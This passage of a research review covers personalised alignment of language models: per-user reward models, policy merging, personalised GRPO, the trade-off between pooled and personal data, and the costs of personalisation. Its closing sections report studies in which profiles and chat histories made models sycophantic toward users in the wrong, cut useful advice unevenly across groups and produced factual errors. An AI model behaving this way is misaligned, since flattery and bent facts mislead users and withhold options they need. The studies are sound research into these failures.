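| Brief, no example | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Long, with an example | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Brief, with an example | 1 | 1 | 2.49 |

Between the first two answers, she should pick the brief one 43% of the time (σ(1.10 − 1.39) ≈ 0.43). The best answer for her is brief and has an example. The prediction would fail if she wanted examples only in answers about mathematics, or if she cared mostly about humour, because neither base function measures an answer's subject or humour.

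PReF learns its base functions from the training choices, so the developer doesn't pick them by hand. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They find a few patterns that explain most of the grid, then adjust these patterns and the users' coefficients together to fit the choices. The resulting base functions don't necessarily match qualities that people have names for, because many different sets give the same predictions. On PRISM, using more than six base functions added little accuracy.

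The method needs several people to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in PRISM, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply the missing judgements.

To learn a new user's coefficients quickly, PReF selects the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain. If Eva had answered four questions about brevity and none about examples, the next pair would differ mainly in their use of examples. This method reached the same accuracy with 15 answers as random selection did with more than 40.

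The 67% win rate over GPT-4o reported earlier (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%) came from 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to set their coefficients, then 15 more between a default answer and a personalised version of it. The base functions came from simulated users, so it's encouraging that they worked for real people at all. But as with FSPO, nobody saw an answer personalised for someone else, so some of the gain may come from rewriting the default answer, whether or not the rewrite was tailored to the user.

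*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires each user's coefficients to be zero or more and to add up to 1. Eva's would become 0.44 and 0.56. With the same base functions, the predicted chance that she picks the brief answer without an example over the long one with an example rises from 43% to 47%. The new coefficients preserve her priorities but lose some information about how consistently she acts on them. Somebody who dislikes examples would need a separate base function that rewards leaving them out. The constraint also gives the model less freedom to fit noise when a user has made only a few choices.

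Bose and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of one pooled reward model, averaging over users who were in the training data and users who weren't:

| Dataset | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, 1,286 participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

LoRe's result on PRISM is surprisingly good, since it had only about four choices per person and PLUS, with a different setup, gained just 3 points on PRISM. The advantage may not carry over to other implementations. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on varied PersonalLLM users, it scored 89.0%, below the pooled model's 90.4%. All these figures measure how well a method predicts choices between finished responses. Rezk and colleagues found that this can be a poor guide to how well a system writes.

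### Combining models or objectives

Once a system knows a user's coefficients, it still needs a policy that can act on them. Training one for every combination would be far too expensive. *Personalized Soups* (2023) proposed training a specialist for each preference separately and merging their weights afterwards. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of a brief model and a friendly one, a user who wants both equally gets

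θ = 0.5 × θ₁ + 0.5 × θ₂

With ten either-or preferences, 20 specialists, one for each option, could be merged to cover all 1,024 combinations. Like the blended specialists described earlier, a merged model may perform worse than one trained on the combined reward. Each user also needs a different set of weights, which makes it harder to serve many users from one copy of the model.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, instead train a single model to adjust its answers to each user's preferences. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, puts these preferences at the start of the prompt as numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. They train the model on the same kinds of question with many different combinations of these numbers.

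They argue that training on a weighted sum of rewards isn't enough, and illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who can either gather wood or catch fish. If an hour of either work earns the same amount and the user's weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, the weighted sum is highest when the fisherman gathers only wood. Any weight on wood above 0.5 gives the same result, so the user can't ask for a mixture. In their experiment, one objective tended to dominate under weighted-sum training.

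Their objective therefore has a second part:

maximise a × ( p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ ) − b × max( 0, error − φ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the user's numbers, J₁ and J₂ are the training objectives for the two rewards, and the error is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the user's numbers. The penalty is zero while the error is below φ. At each step the method sets a and b to find a change that improves both parts, if there is one.

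Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user's numbers mean. In the fisherman example, gathering only wood is right if the numbers measure how much the user values each thing, but wrong if they describe the mixture the user wants. The second part of the objective can also penalise a model for improving on both qualities. With settings of 0.7 and 0.3, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 have no error, but rewards of 1 and 1 have an error of 0.29. The first part has the opposite effect, so the result depends on the balance between them.

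He et al. tested 11 settings for each of two pairs of qualities. The mix of rewards followed the order of the settings perfectly for both pairs (Kendall's τ of 1.00). Rewarded Soups, another method that merges specialists, did almost as well, with 1.00 and 0.96.

The methods differed more in how high their rewards were. The researchers measured this by hypervolume, the area of reward combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. For humour and helpfulness, Multi-Objective Control scored 14.2 and the three other methods scored between 6.1 and 6.8. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 10.2 and the others between 8.9 and 9.3. All these scores came from reward models, so the results show that one model can follow the settings, but not that people would like its answers. Training a model with 7 billion parameters took only one graphics card.

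### Scaling rewards by the history of the user's group

A conditioned policy could still neglect some users if their feedback has less influence on training. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with their method described earlier, Personalized GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, the training signal for response i to a prompt, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − average reward in this set of responses ) / spread of rewards in this set

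Personalized GRPO replaces both statistics with running totals for the user's preference group p:

Ãᵢ = ( Rᵢ − μ_p ) / σ_p

Here μ_p and σ_p are the average and spread of all rewards so far for that preference group. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO mixes rewards from different kinds of users. If most users' responses earn about 0.8 and a minority's earn about 0.3, a good response for the minority would look bad compared with the overall average.

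But their algorithm draws each set of responses for one preference and one prompt, so no other user's reward enters the average and the problem they describe doesn't arise. In their appendix, they accept that a constant difference in reward level between groups cancels out in ordinary GRPO. Their argument would apply to a method that averages rewards over a batch of different users.

To see what does change, suppose a preference group has a past average of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2, and the model writes two responses to each prompt:

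| Prompt | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Personalized GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 and 0.7 | −1 and +1 | +1 and +2 |
| Hard | 0.1 and 0.2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and −0.5 |

Wang and colleagues give the general relation, in which μ_G and σ_G are the average and spread for the current set of responses:

Ãᵢ = (σ_G / σ_p) × Aᵢ + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p

The second term, which comes from the change of baseline, raises both advantages for the easy prompt and lowers both for the hard one. Pushing all responses to a prompt up by the same amount has no effect on average, because their probabilities must still add up to 1, but it adds noise in any one batch. GRPO's baseline should usually be less noisy, because it accounts for the difficulty of each prompt.

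The first term comes from the change of scale. Under GRPO, the two advantages are 2 apart for both prompts. Under Personalized GRPO, they are 1 apart for the easy prompt and 0.5 apart for the hard one, in proportion to the gaps in reward. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the choice of response matters more. This may well be useful, but a single history shared by all users would have the same effect.

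Wang and colleagues also argue that GRPO favours groups whose feedback is less noisy. Their method doesn't fix that either, because dividing a reward by σ_p instead of σ_G scales the signal and the noise equally.

They tested whether the choice of groups matters. On the film task described earlier, ten groups based on age, gender and occupation gave higher training rewards than one group containing everybody, while ten random groups gave no gain. This is the best evidence for their explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the algebra. The reward on this task is almost entirely 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The spread of such a reward is 0.50 for a group with 50% right answers and 0.46 for one with 70%, so giving each group its own scale changes very little unless the groups differ very much. The comparison also used one model on one dataset, with no repeated runs reported,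 so the gain could be due to chance.

The gains in generated text were mostly small. With Qwen3-8B, word overlap with reference texts (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.608 to 0.627 for simulated music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 for book reviews, and from 0.434 to 0.465 for descriptions of a user's next song. The book-review test hardly concerns users, because its "preference groups" are the star ratings that the prompt asks for.

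Training on these narrow personalised tasks barely changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.06 points of its original 71.29%, and the smaller Gemma-2B lost at most 0.6 points. However, MMLU doesn't measure safety.

### When other users' rewards help

Even with an accurate reward model for every user, some rewards are much harder to train on than others. If one user wants a robot to run very fast but it can barely walk, all its attempts may get about the same low score, so training can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Training the robot first for a user who wants a moderate pace could improve it enough to learn from the first user's reward.

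Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, turn this idea into a method called CurriPO:

1. Test every saved policy against every user's reward model.
2. Leave out users whom no saved policy serves above a minimum level, since their rewards are still out of reach.
3. Among the rest, pick the user who is worst served, and start from the saved policy that serves them best.
4. Train it on that user's reward, with a KL penalty for straying from the starting policy, and save the result.
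5. Repeat until every user is served well enough or the training budget runs out, then give each user the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

A policy trained for one user can therefore be the starting point for training policies for several other users. The method can also train a user's policy again if a later policy is a better starting point.

Kim and Choi tested this on two simulated robots with 12 scripted users, who wanted different speeds and, in some tests, different energy use or height. With noise-free feedback, average user satisfaction was 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the best rival method, depending on the task. Training took 1.1 hours, versus 2.6 for training a policy for each user directly. In these tests, differences between users made it easier to serve them all.

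CurriPO stores many policies and assigns one to each user, instead of producing a single conditioned policy. This is practical for small robot controllers but takes much more computing resources for large language models, on which Kim and Choi haven't tested it. Language models can also already write a reasonable answer to most requests before this training, so fewer users may have rewards that the model can't obtain at the start.

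## When does learning individual preferences beat pooling everyone's data?

A system can learn a user's preferences only from the data that user supplies, and most users supply very little. In the version of PRISM that Rezk and colleagues used, the average training user made 22 comparisons. A model fitted to 22 comparisons will reflect some chance choices as well as the user's preferences. Pooling everyone's comparisons provides far more data, but the model then learns an average preference that may suit few of its users.

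In statistical terms, the pooled model's error is bias, because it remains however much data the developer collects, while the personal model's error is variance, because it comes from a small sample.

### How many comparisons does one user need?

Let z be the chance that a user picks the shorter of two answers, and suppose it averages 0.6 across users. A pooled model with unlimited data predicts 0.6 for everybody. Its average squared error is s², the variance of z between users. A personal model predicts the share of short answers among the user's own n choices, and its average squared error is E[z(1 − z)]/n. The two errors are equal when

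n = E[z(1 − z)] / s² = (0.24 − s²) / s²

| Spread between users (s) | Squared error of the pooled model | Choices a user must make before a personal model matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 95 |

When users are more alike, each of them has to supply more data before a personal model beats one trained on everyone's data. These figures are for one quality, and a model that has to learn a user's taste in length, tone and detail from the same choices needs more data.

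The developer can also combine the two predictions. The best weight on the user's own choices is s² / (s² + E[z(1 − z)]/n), which grows as the user makes more choices. At the break-even point the weight is one half, and the combined prediction has half the error of either model alone. Shen and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses the same principle.

Squared error isn't quite what users care about, since a slightly wrong z often leads to the same answer. As shown earlier, personalisation beats the shared answer only if the system misjudges a smaller share of users than the share in the minority. Suppose everyone picks their favourite 60% of the time and 30% of users are in the minority. If the system goes by the majority of a user's own choices, it misjudges 32% of users after five choices and 29% after seven, so it needs seven choices per user to beat the shared answer. If only 10%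 of users are in the minority, it needs about 40. If people pick their favourite 85% of the time, one choice is enough when the minority is 30%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this trade-off in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. They measure how much users differ by R², the average squared distance between each user's best model parameters and the average of those parameters. One pooled model is about as good as any method can guarantee if R² is below roughly 1/n, and training separately on each user's data is about as good as any method can guarantee if R² is above that. A developer who doesn't know R² can train both ways and keep whichever does better on new data.

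"About as good" ignores constant factors, though, so the halving of error in the example doesn't count as an improvement under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that users have similar amounts of data and that the training loss curves upwards around a single lowest point, unlike the loss of a large language model.

Rezk and colleagues' results fit the trade-off fairly well. In their test of style preferences on Reddit summaries, the ten training users made 2,097 comparisons each and the new users made 100 each. The most accurate personalised reward model was right 87% of the time for new users, compared with 74% for the pooled model. On PRISM, where new users made fewer than 15 comparisons each, the pooled model did best. The two datasets also differ in what people were judging, so the amount of data may not fully explain the results.

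A larger pooled model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, where models guessed which answer suited a particular user, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 66% to 75% across the three subject areas, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 63% to 67%.

### Sharing what users have in common

Users who want different things may still judge answers by the same qualities. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed reward models that rely on this, weighting the same base functions differently for each user, as PReF and LoRe do.

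With m users who make n comparisons each, and d base functions, their theorem limits how much reward a user loses through estimation error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

loss ≤ √( (complexity of the base functions)/(m × n) + d/n )

The first term shrinks when anyone makes more comparisons, but the second shrinks only when each user makes more. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than √(d/n), so data from other people can't fully replace a user's own. To halve that part of the loss, a user has to make four times as many comparisons.

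Sharing still helps a lot because it leaves much less to learn about each person. Suppose a language model describes each answer by 4,096 numbers, and a developer wants reward models for 1,000 users. Separate models need 4,096 coefficients per user, or about 4.1 million in total. With six shared base functions, the developer needs 4,096 × 6 coefficients to define the functions and six for each user, or about 31,000 in total. For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and learns only six coefficients.

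Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, asked how a developer should collect the comparisons. They limit the gap between a reward model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population. When there are many raters, the main term in their limit is proportional to

√( (W/n + B) / m )

W is how much the model's error varies across one rater's comparisons, and B is how much the average error varies across raters. If the number of raters, m, is fixed, B/m remains even with unlimited comparisons from each rater. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is therefore lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. With W = 0.10 and B = 0.02, for example, 1,000 raters who make one comparison each give a main term about a quarter as large as 10 raters who make 100 each.

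This advice conflicts with the need to learn individual preferences. With one comparison per person, a developer can learn a lot about the population but very little about each person's coefficients, as the d/n term in Park and colleagues' theorem shows. The developer needs comparisons from many people to learn the base functions, and several from each person to learn how that person weighs them.

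Barreto and colleagues also show that a model that can tell users apart gains nothing from it if everybody agrees, and may need more data to reach the same accuracy, but can reach a lower error than any model that treats users alike if they disagree. In their experiments, the benefit of an adaptive reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much their preferences differed.

### Grouping similar users

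A developer can also sort users into a few groups and train one model for each. Suppose half of all users have a z near 0.8 and half near 0.4, with a spread of 0.05 within each half. A personal model beats the overall average after about 5 choices, but it needs about 79 to beat the average of the user's own half. Ten choices are enough to put about nine in ten users in the right half. The group model is therefore probably the best of the three for users who make between roughly 10 and 79 choices.

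Park and colleagues give a limit for this approach too. Their method sorts users into groups much as the max-min method does. One part of the limit grows with the number of groups, because each group has less data. Another part measures how much users differ from their own group, and shrinks as groups become smaller and their members more alike. The first part probably overstates the noise, because it depends on the number of comparisons per user even though members of a group share their data.

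The researchers tested both approaches on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. Each annotator supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. With Llama 3 8B, both individual coefficients and a split into two groups predicted choices significantly better than a pooled reward model. Both did worse when the researchers froze the language model and trained only the last layer, which suggests that the model's existing features don't capture how people's preferences differ. The test shows that these differences can be learned, but few chatbot users will ever make 5,373 comparisons, so it doesn't show that a product could learn them.

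### Eight methods on three datasets

The gains from learning individual preferences depend heavily on who the users are. *When Personalization Meets Reality* compares the same eight methods on each of three datasets, of which only TL;DR has real users. The methods include a reward model with no further training and one trained on pooled data.

The datasets also differ in how evenly their users split. The share of pairs on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority is 98% in P-SOUPS, 27% in TL;DR and 16% in Personal-LLM. The eight users in Personal-LLM disagree on 87% of its pairs, so on most of those pairs only one or two users differ from the majority.

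The figures below are average accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Retrieved examples of the user's choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL (infers a hidden user type) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO (learns from many users how to adapt to a few examples) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
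| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalised reward model (Li and colleagues' method) | 86% | 88% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, the best personalised model beats the pooled one by 37 points. Pooled training can't do better than chance there, because the simulated users have opposite preferences, which cancel out when pooled. On TL;DR, separate models do slightly worse than pooling, and most other methods do no better. Li and colleagues' method gains 4 points, but only 3 over a reward model that was not trained on the dataset.

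The row for user IDs shows that access to the right information isn't enough, because the model receives each user's ID but hasn't learned to use it on P-SOUPS. Retrieved examples probably did poorly because these tests used an old model, Llama 2 7B. Rezk and colleagues found that examples in the prompt worked well with newer models.

The ranking of the methods changes with the amount of training data. With 1,000 samples, separate models scored 56% on TL;DR and the pooled model scored 59%. On P-SOUPS, with the same number of samples, separate models scored 74% and Li and colleagues' method scored 55%. With 10,000 samples, their method scored 83% and separate models scored 79%. Sharing can therefore do worse than separate training when people disagree strongly and the system hasn't yet learned what they disagree about.

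Averages also hide the results for the minority user in Personal-LLM. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences correctly 35% of the time, compared with 71% for a separate model. Li and colleagues' method averaged 88% for the other seven users, compared with 82% for separate models, but only 57% for the minority user. Part of the method's training loss uses a generic user, which may pull its predictions towards the majority. GPO did best for the minority user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two others.

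VPL had the same accuracy as the pooled model for each of the eight users. Unless this is a copying error, VPL hadn't learned to tell these users apart.

### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

The same study tested how well a system adapts to simulated new users from Personal-LLM. For comparison, separate models trained on the full data reached 85%.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
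|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user's choices | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices made it worse, even with 300 choices. This is an example of the variance problem, because 300 comparisons are far too few to constrain a large model. GPO avoids this by learning from other users how preferences tend to vary, so it needs only a few choices from the new user.

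Real people would probably need more than 30 comparisons because they sometimes contradict themselves, which the simulated users never do. GPO also may not work as well on other datasets. On TL;DR, it scored 5 points below the pooled model, even for users in the training data.

### How large is the personalisation tax?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* also warns that personalisation can lower scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The figures below are accuracies on Reward Bench, and "hard chat" means pairs of answers that are difficult to tell apart.

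| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS, separate for each user | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| Personal-LLM, separate for each user | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| TL;DR, separate for each user | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |

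The separate models did lose performance, but the pooled model lost more on every test and every dataset. Most of these losses therefore seem to come from fine-tuning a good reward model on narrow or contradictory data, which a developer can do without personalising anything. On P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled model lost 22 and 26. The separate models' 20-point loss was on ordinary chat.

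With the real annotators in TL;DR, separate models did no worse than a pooled one. They also had little to gain, so this doesn't show that personalisation has no downside where people disagree. All these figures are for reward models, not policies. A policy trained with a worse reward model might become less safe, but the KL penalty or a separate safety reward could prevent some of the damage. Finding out would require training the policies and testing their outputs.

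### Why differences between users can speed up learning

Disagreement among users hurts a pooled model, but it can help a personalised system learn the qualities that matter to people. Suppose every user values brevity and examples equally. The system can then learn only the sum of the two qualities from their choices, not a separate base function for scoring each. If a new user wants examples but doesn't mind length, the system has no base function for that preference. If some existing users had cared mostly about brevity and others mostly about examples, the system could have learned both functions. Park and colleagues' theorem assumes this kind of variety, with users' coefficients spread across all the base functions.

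Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to state exactly how much users must differ for personalised methods to beat pooling. Kang wanted to explain why these methods win in some studies but often lose in others, such as Rezk and colleagues'. Kang's condition is that users must differ in the qualities that can change which answer is best for someone. The system does not need to learn about a quality that never affects which answer is best.

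Kang measures success by cumulative regret, the total reward that users lose over time because the system's top-ranked answer isn't their best one. If the condition holds, a simple method that keeps refitting the model to all choices so far has bounded regret, so after some point it makes almost no further mistakes. If the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so mistakes become rarer but total regret keeps growing. For a fixed dataset, the fast rate means each tenfold cut in regret takes a constant number of extra comparisons, rather than ten times as many.

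The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards are weighted sums of shared base functions. It also assumes that the possible models form a compact set, which roughly means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Each user's best answer must also beat every other answer by at least some fixed margin. This is hard to accept for language models, because changing one unimportant word can produce an answer that is almost exactly as good. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that a developer can treat differences too small to notice as no difference.

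These assumptions may already guarantee the diversity condition. The condition fails only if there are pairs of models that predict almost the same choices for every user but recommend different answers. In a compact set, models whose predictions become indistinguishable must also have nearly equal rewards, and once those rewards differ by less than half the margin, both models recommend the same answer. If this argument is right, the slow-learning case can't arise under the theorem's assumptions. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets lists only compactness and the margin as assumptions.

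The simulations don't settle how much diversity among users matters. In the main one, ten users had preferences over ten hidden qualities, and regret levelled off well before the end of 400,000 rounds. But those users were diverse, and there was no matching run without that diversity. Diversity may matter most for people who join later, as in the case of brevity and examples, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

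### The best single policy as a baseline

Even when personalisation helps some users, a developer has to decide how much each user should get. Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026) studied this decision in *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, using small models that classify images or heart recordings. They didn't test language models.

After five rounds of federated training, each client could use the global model unchanged or retrain part of it on local data. There were six levels, from no retraining, through the last layer only, to the whole model. The researchers scored each level for each client as

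utility = classification score − cost weight × cost

The classification score runs from 0 to 1. The resource score combines computing time, memory, communication and similar items, scaled so that each client's least demanding level scores 0 and its most demanding level scores 1. Several policies were compared with an "oracle" that picks the best level for every client after seeing all the results.

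| Policy | Average utility lost, relative to the oracle |
|---|---|
| Best single level for all clients | 6.5% |
| Global model for all clients | 28.2% |
| Random level for each client | 189.3% |
| Full retraining for all clients | 409.0% |

The figure for full retraining mostly reflects the cost scale. At the highest cost weight, 2, full retraining subtracts 2 points from every client's utility, while a perfect classifier adds only 1. If the oracle's utility is 0.5, a policy with a utility of −1 falls short of it by 300%. When the cost weight was zero and clients' data differed greatly, the oracle chose one of the three deepest levels for about half the clients in one image dataset.

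The 6.5% is more informative. In these tests, choosing one good level for every client captured most of the benefit of choosing separately for each. The true benefit of separate choices is probably even smaller than measured, because the oracle picks the highest of six noisy scores for each client, which inflates its result. This doesn't show that personalisation is unnecessary, because clients can share a level and still have different models, as they do when each retrains the last layer.

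The same kind of baseline would make studies of language models easier to interpret. A personalised method should be compared with the best policy that treats everyone alike, trained on the same data and tuned as carefully. Many studies don't do this, including the FSPO test with real people described earlier. Rezk and colleagues partly attribute the gap between their results and earlier claims to missing non-personalised baselines. The personalisation tax is also quite different when measured against a pooled model rather than one with no fine-tuning.

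If a personalised method wins on average, a developer may do better to turn it on for everyone than only for the users it seems to help, because accuracy measured on one user's data is noisy. With 20 test comparisons from a user and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points. The developer can't reliably detect a 5-point gain for one person from so little data, but can detect it across a thousand people.

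## What can personalisation cost the user and other people?

Accuracy at predicting users' choices doesn't measure all the effects of turning personalisation on for everyone. Users may prefer answers that flatter them, and an answer that pleases one person may harm another. Personalisation may also reduce safety and reasoning ability, a loss that researchers have measured on reward models. But most of the evidence on harm concerns a simpler kind of personalisation, in which the developer puts a description of the user, or notes from past conversations, into the prompt of a finished model. The model then acts as a conditioned policy without further training.

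### What a user profile does to the answers

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of personalisation with a test called PRISK. They gave 13 models the same questions under four conditions: with no context, with a profile of the user, with passages from the user's earlier conversations, and with both. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, finances and emotional state. Some profiles came from Reddit posts and others were synthetic. The earlier conversations were all synthetic, and were related to the question's topic but didn't help answer it.

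PRISK gives three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The first drops when an answer brings in personal details the question doesn't call for. When a user profiled as a widowed, retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then compared GDP to a city's crime statistics. When a student who had recently become a parent asked what a balance sheet shows, the same model explained it and then suggested counselling.

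The second score covers open-ended requests for advice. The researchers collected the options that a model suggested across 50 profiles and marked the ones that would be useful to each user. The score is the share of those useful options that appear in the model's answers to that user. For the third score, a judge model compares the personalised answer with a generic one and marks it down for moving towards the user's preferences.

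These are the averages across the 13 models:

| | No context | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Includes useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Stays neutral | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Before rounding, the drops from the first column to the last are 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. Wang and colleagues call them average degradations, which wrongly suggests that the models became about half as good. On standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by 4.3% at most.

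The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The answer about GDP was correct, so an accuracy test would give it full marks, while PRISK penalises the remark about crime. Without a profile, the PRISK score is near 100 almost by definition, since a model with no personal details can't mention any. An average of 54 is about 3.2 on the judge's original 1-to-5 scale. So the profiles changed the answers a lot, but they did little damage to general ability, at least in the three models for which the paper gives accuracy figures.

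The narrowing of advice looks more serious than the stray remarks. With both kinds of context, users were given about half as many helpful options. Some would be happy with a shorter, better-chosen list, which the score doesn't account for. But the omissions also varied with users' gender, age and physical health, so two people who could both use an option might not both hear about it, and neither would know what was missing.

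The third score mixes harm with ordinary personalisation, because a personalised model is meant to move towards the user's preference on questions of taste. A clearer case comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the writer 67.5% of the time without a profile. The researchers report that this rose by 19.5% when the model had a profile.

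The models mostly followed whatever preference the profile stated. When the researchers reversed it, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite position. But models differed widely in how well they avoided irrelevant personal details. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6, so a developer can apparently prevent much of this problem.

As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had five models decide whether they needed the personal information before answering. The average score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91, but the score for useful options rose only from 35 to 43, and the neutrality score from 12 to about 40. Both of these had been around 80 with no context. It seems much easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's details than to stop those details from shaping its advice.

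Most of these scores come from a judge model. Six people checked a sample of 102 records and agreed with the judge 84% to 90% of the time, but they saw its scores and reasons, which may have swayed them. They also rated how useful the answers were, and the size of the change in a model's behaviour poorly predicted the change in usefulness.

### When a user's history leads to wrong answers

The small drop in accuracy in PRISK may understate the risk to facts, because its conversations contained nothing that bore on the answer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, looked for cases in which a user's history makes a model get a fact wrong. They count an error as caused by personalisation if

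the most likely answer given x is correct, but the most likely answer given x and u is wrong

where x is the question and u is the information about the user. Suppose a user has often praised one novelist and asks which of two novelists was born first. The error would be to name the favourite when the same model, without the history, names the other one correctly.

Their benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half need the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers tested three open models with four ways of adding the history to the prompt. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 9% and 40%, and it fell as they included more of the history. The benchmark was designed to expose this problem, so errors in everyday use could be far rarer.

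The proposed explanation concerns the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that it computes at each layer. Adding the history shifts this state by

v = h(x, u) − h(x)

Sun and colleagues argue that the shift caused by personalisation overlaps with the directions that carry factual information, so a push towards the user's interests also moves the model away from the right answer. A shift at right angles to those directions would leave the facts unaffected. Sun and colleagues found that adding the user's history changed the internal representation of an answer more when the personalised answer was wrong. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a wrong answer usually contains different words from the right one, so its representation would differ whatever caused the mistake.

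The repair works while the model is answering:

1. Find the layer at which the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. Train a small classifier on that layer's hidden state to estimate the probability p that the history is doing harm.
3. If p is high, remove the shift v, which restores the state the model would have had without the history.
4. If p is low, make a smaller adjustment, towards the typical state for factual questions when p is above one half and towards the typical state for personal questions when it is below.

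The researchers tested this mixed version against a hard one, which uses only the removal in step 3, and a soft one, which uses only the adjustments in step 4. Averaged over the three models and four methods, accuracy was:

| | Questions about the user | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 36% | 24% |
| Soft version | 36% | 29% |
| Hard version | 31% | 79% |
| Mixed version | 35% | 79% |

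Almost all of the improvement on facts comes from switching personalisation off. The soft adjustments mainly help the mixed version keep its accuracy on personal questions, where it loses about 1 point, compared with 5 for the hard version. So the main achievement is a classifier that detects when to ignore the history. Detecting this may be easier in the benchmark than in real use, because every benchmark question is either personal or factual. Someone who asks whether a new medicine is safe with the pills they mentioned last week needs the model to use both their history and the facts.

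Users could also come to believe errors of this kind. Sun and colleagues had small language models play students who questioned a larger model about facts they didn't know. The simulated students were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model was personalised than when it wasn't, and the mixed repair recovered 7 points. Real students might notice an odd answer or check it elsewhere, so a test with people could give quite different results.

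### Past conversations and agreement

Both of those studies used at least some artificial histories, while *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones. For two weeks, 38 students at American universities asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten scenarios adapted from posts on the same Reddit forum, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

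They compared answers given with no context, with the student's full conversations, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student drawn from those conversations). Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
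| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the writer in fewer than a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. GPT 5.1 received the same information without becoming noticeably more agreeable.

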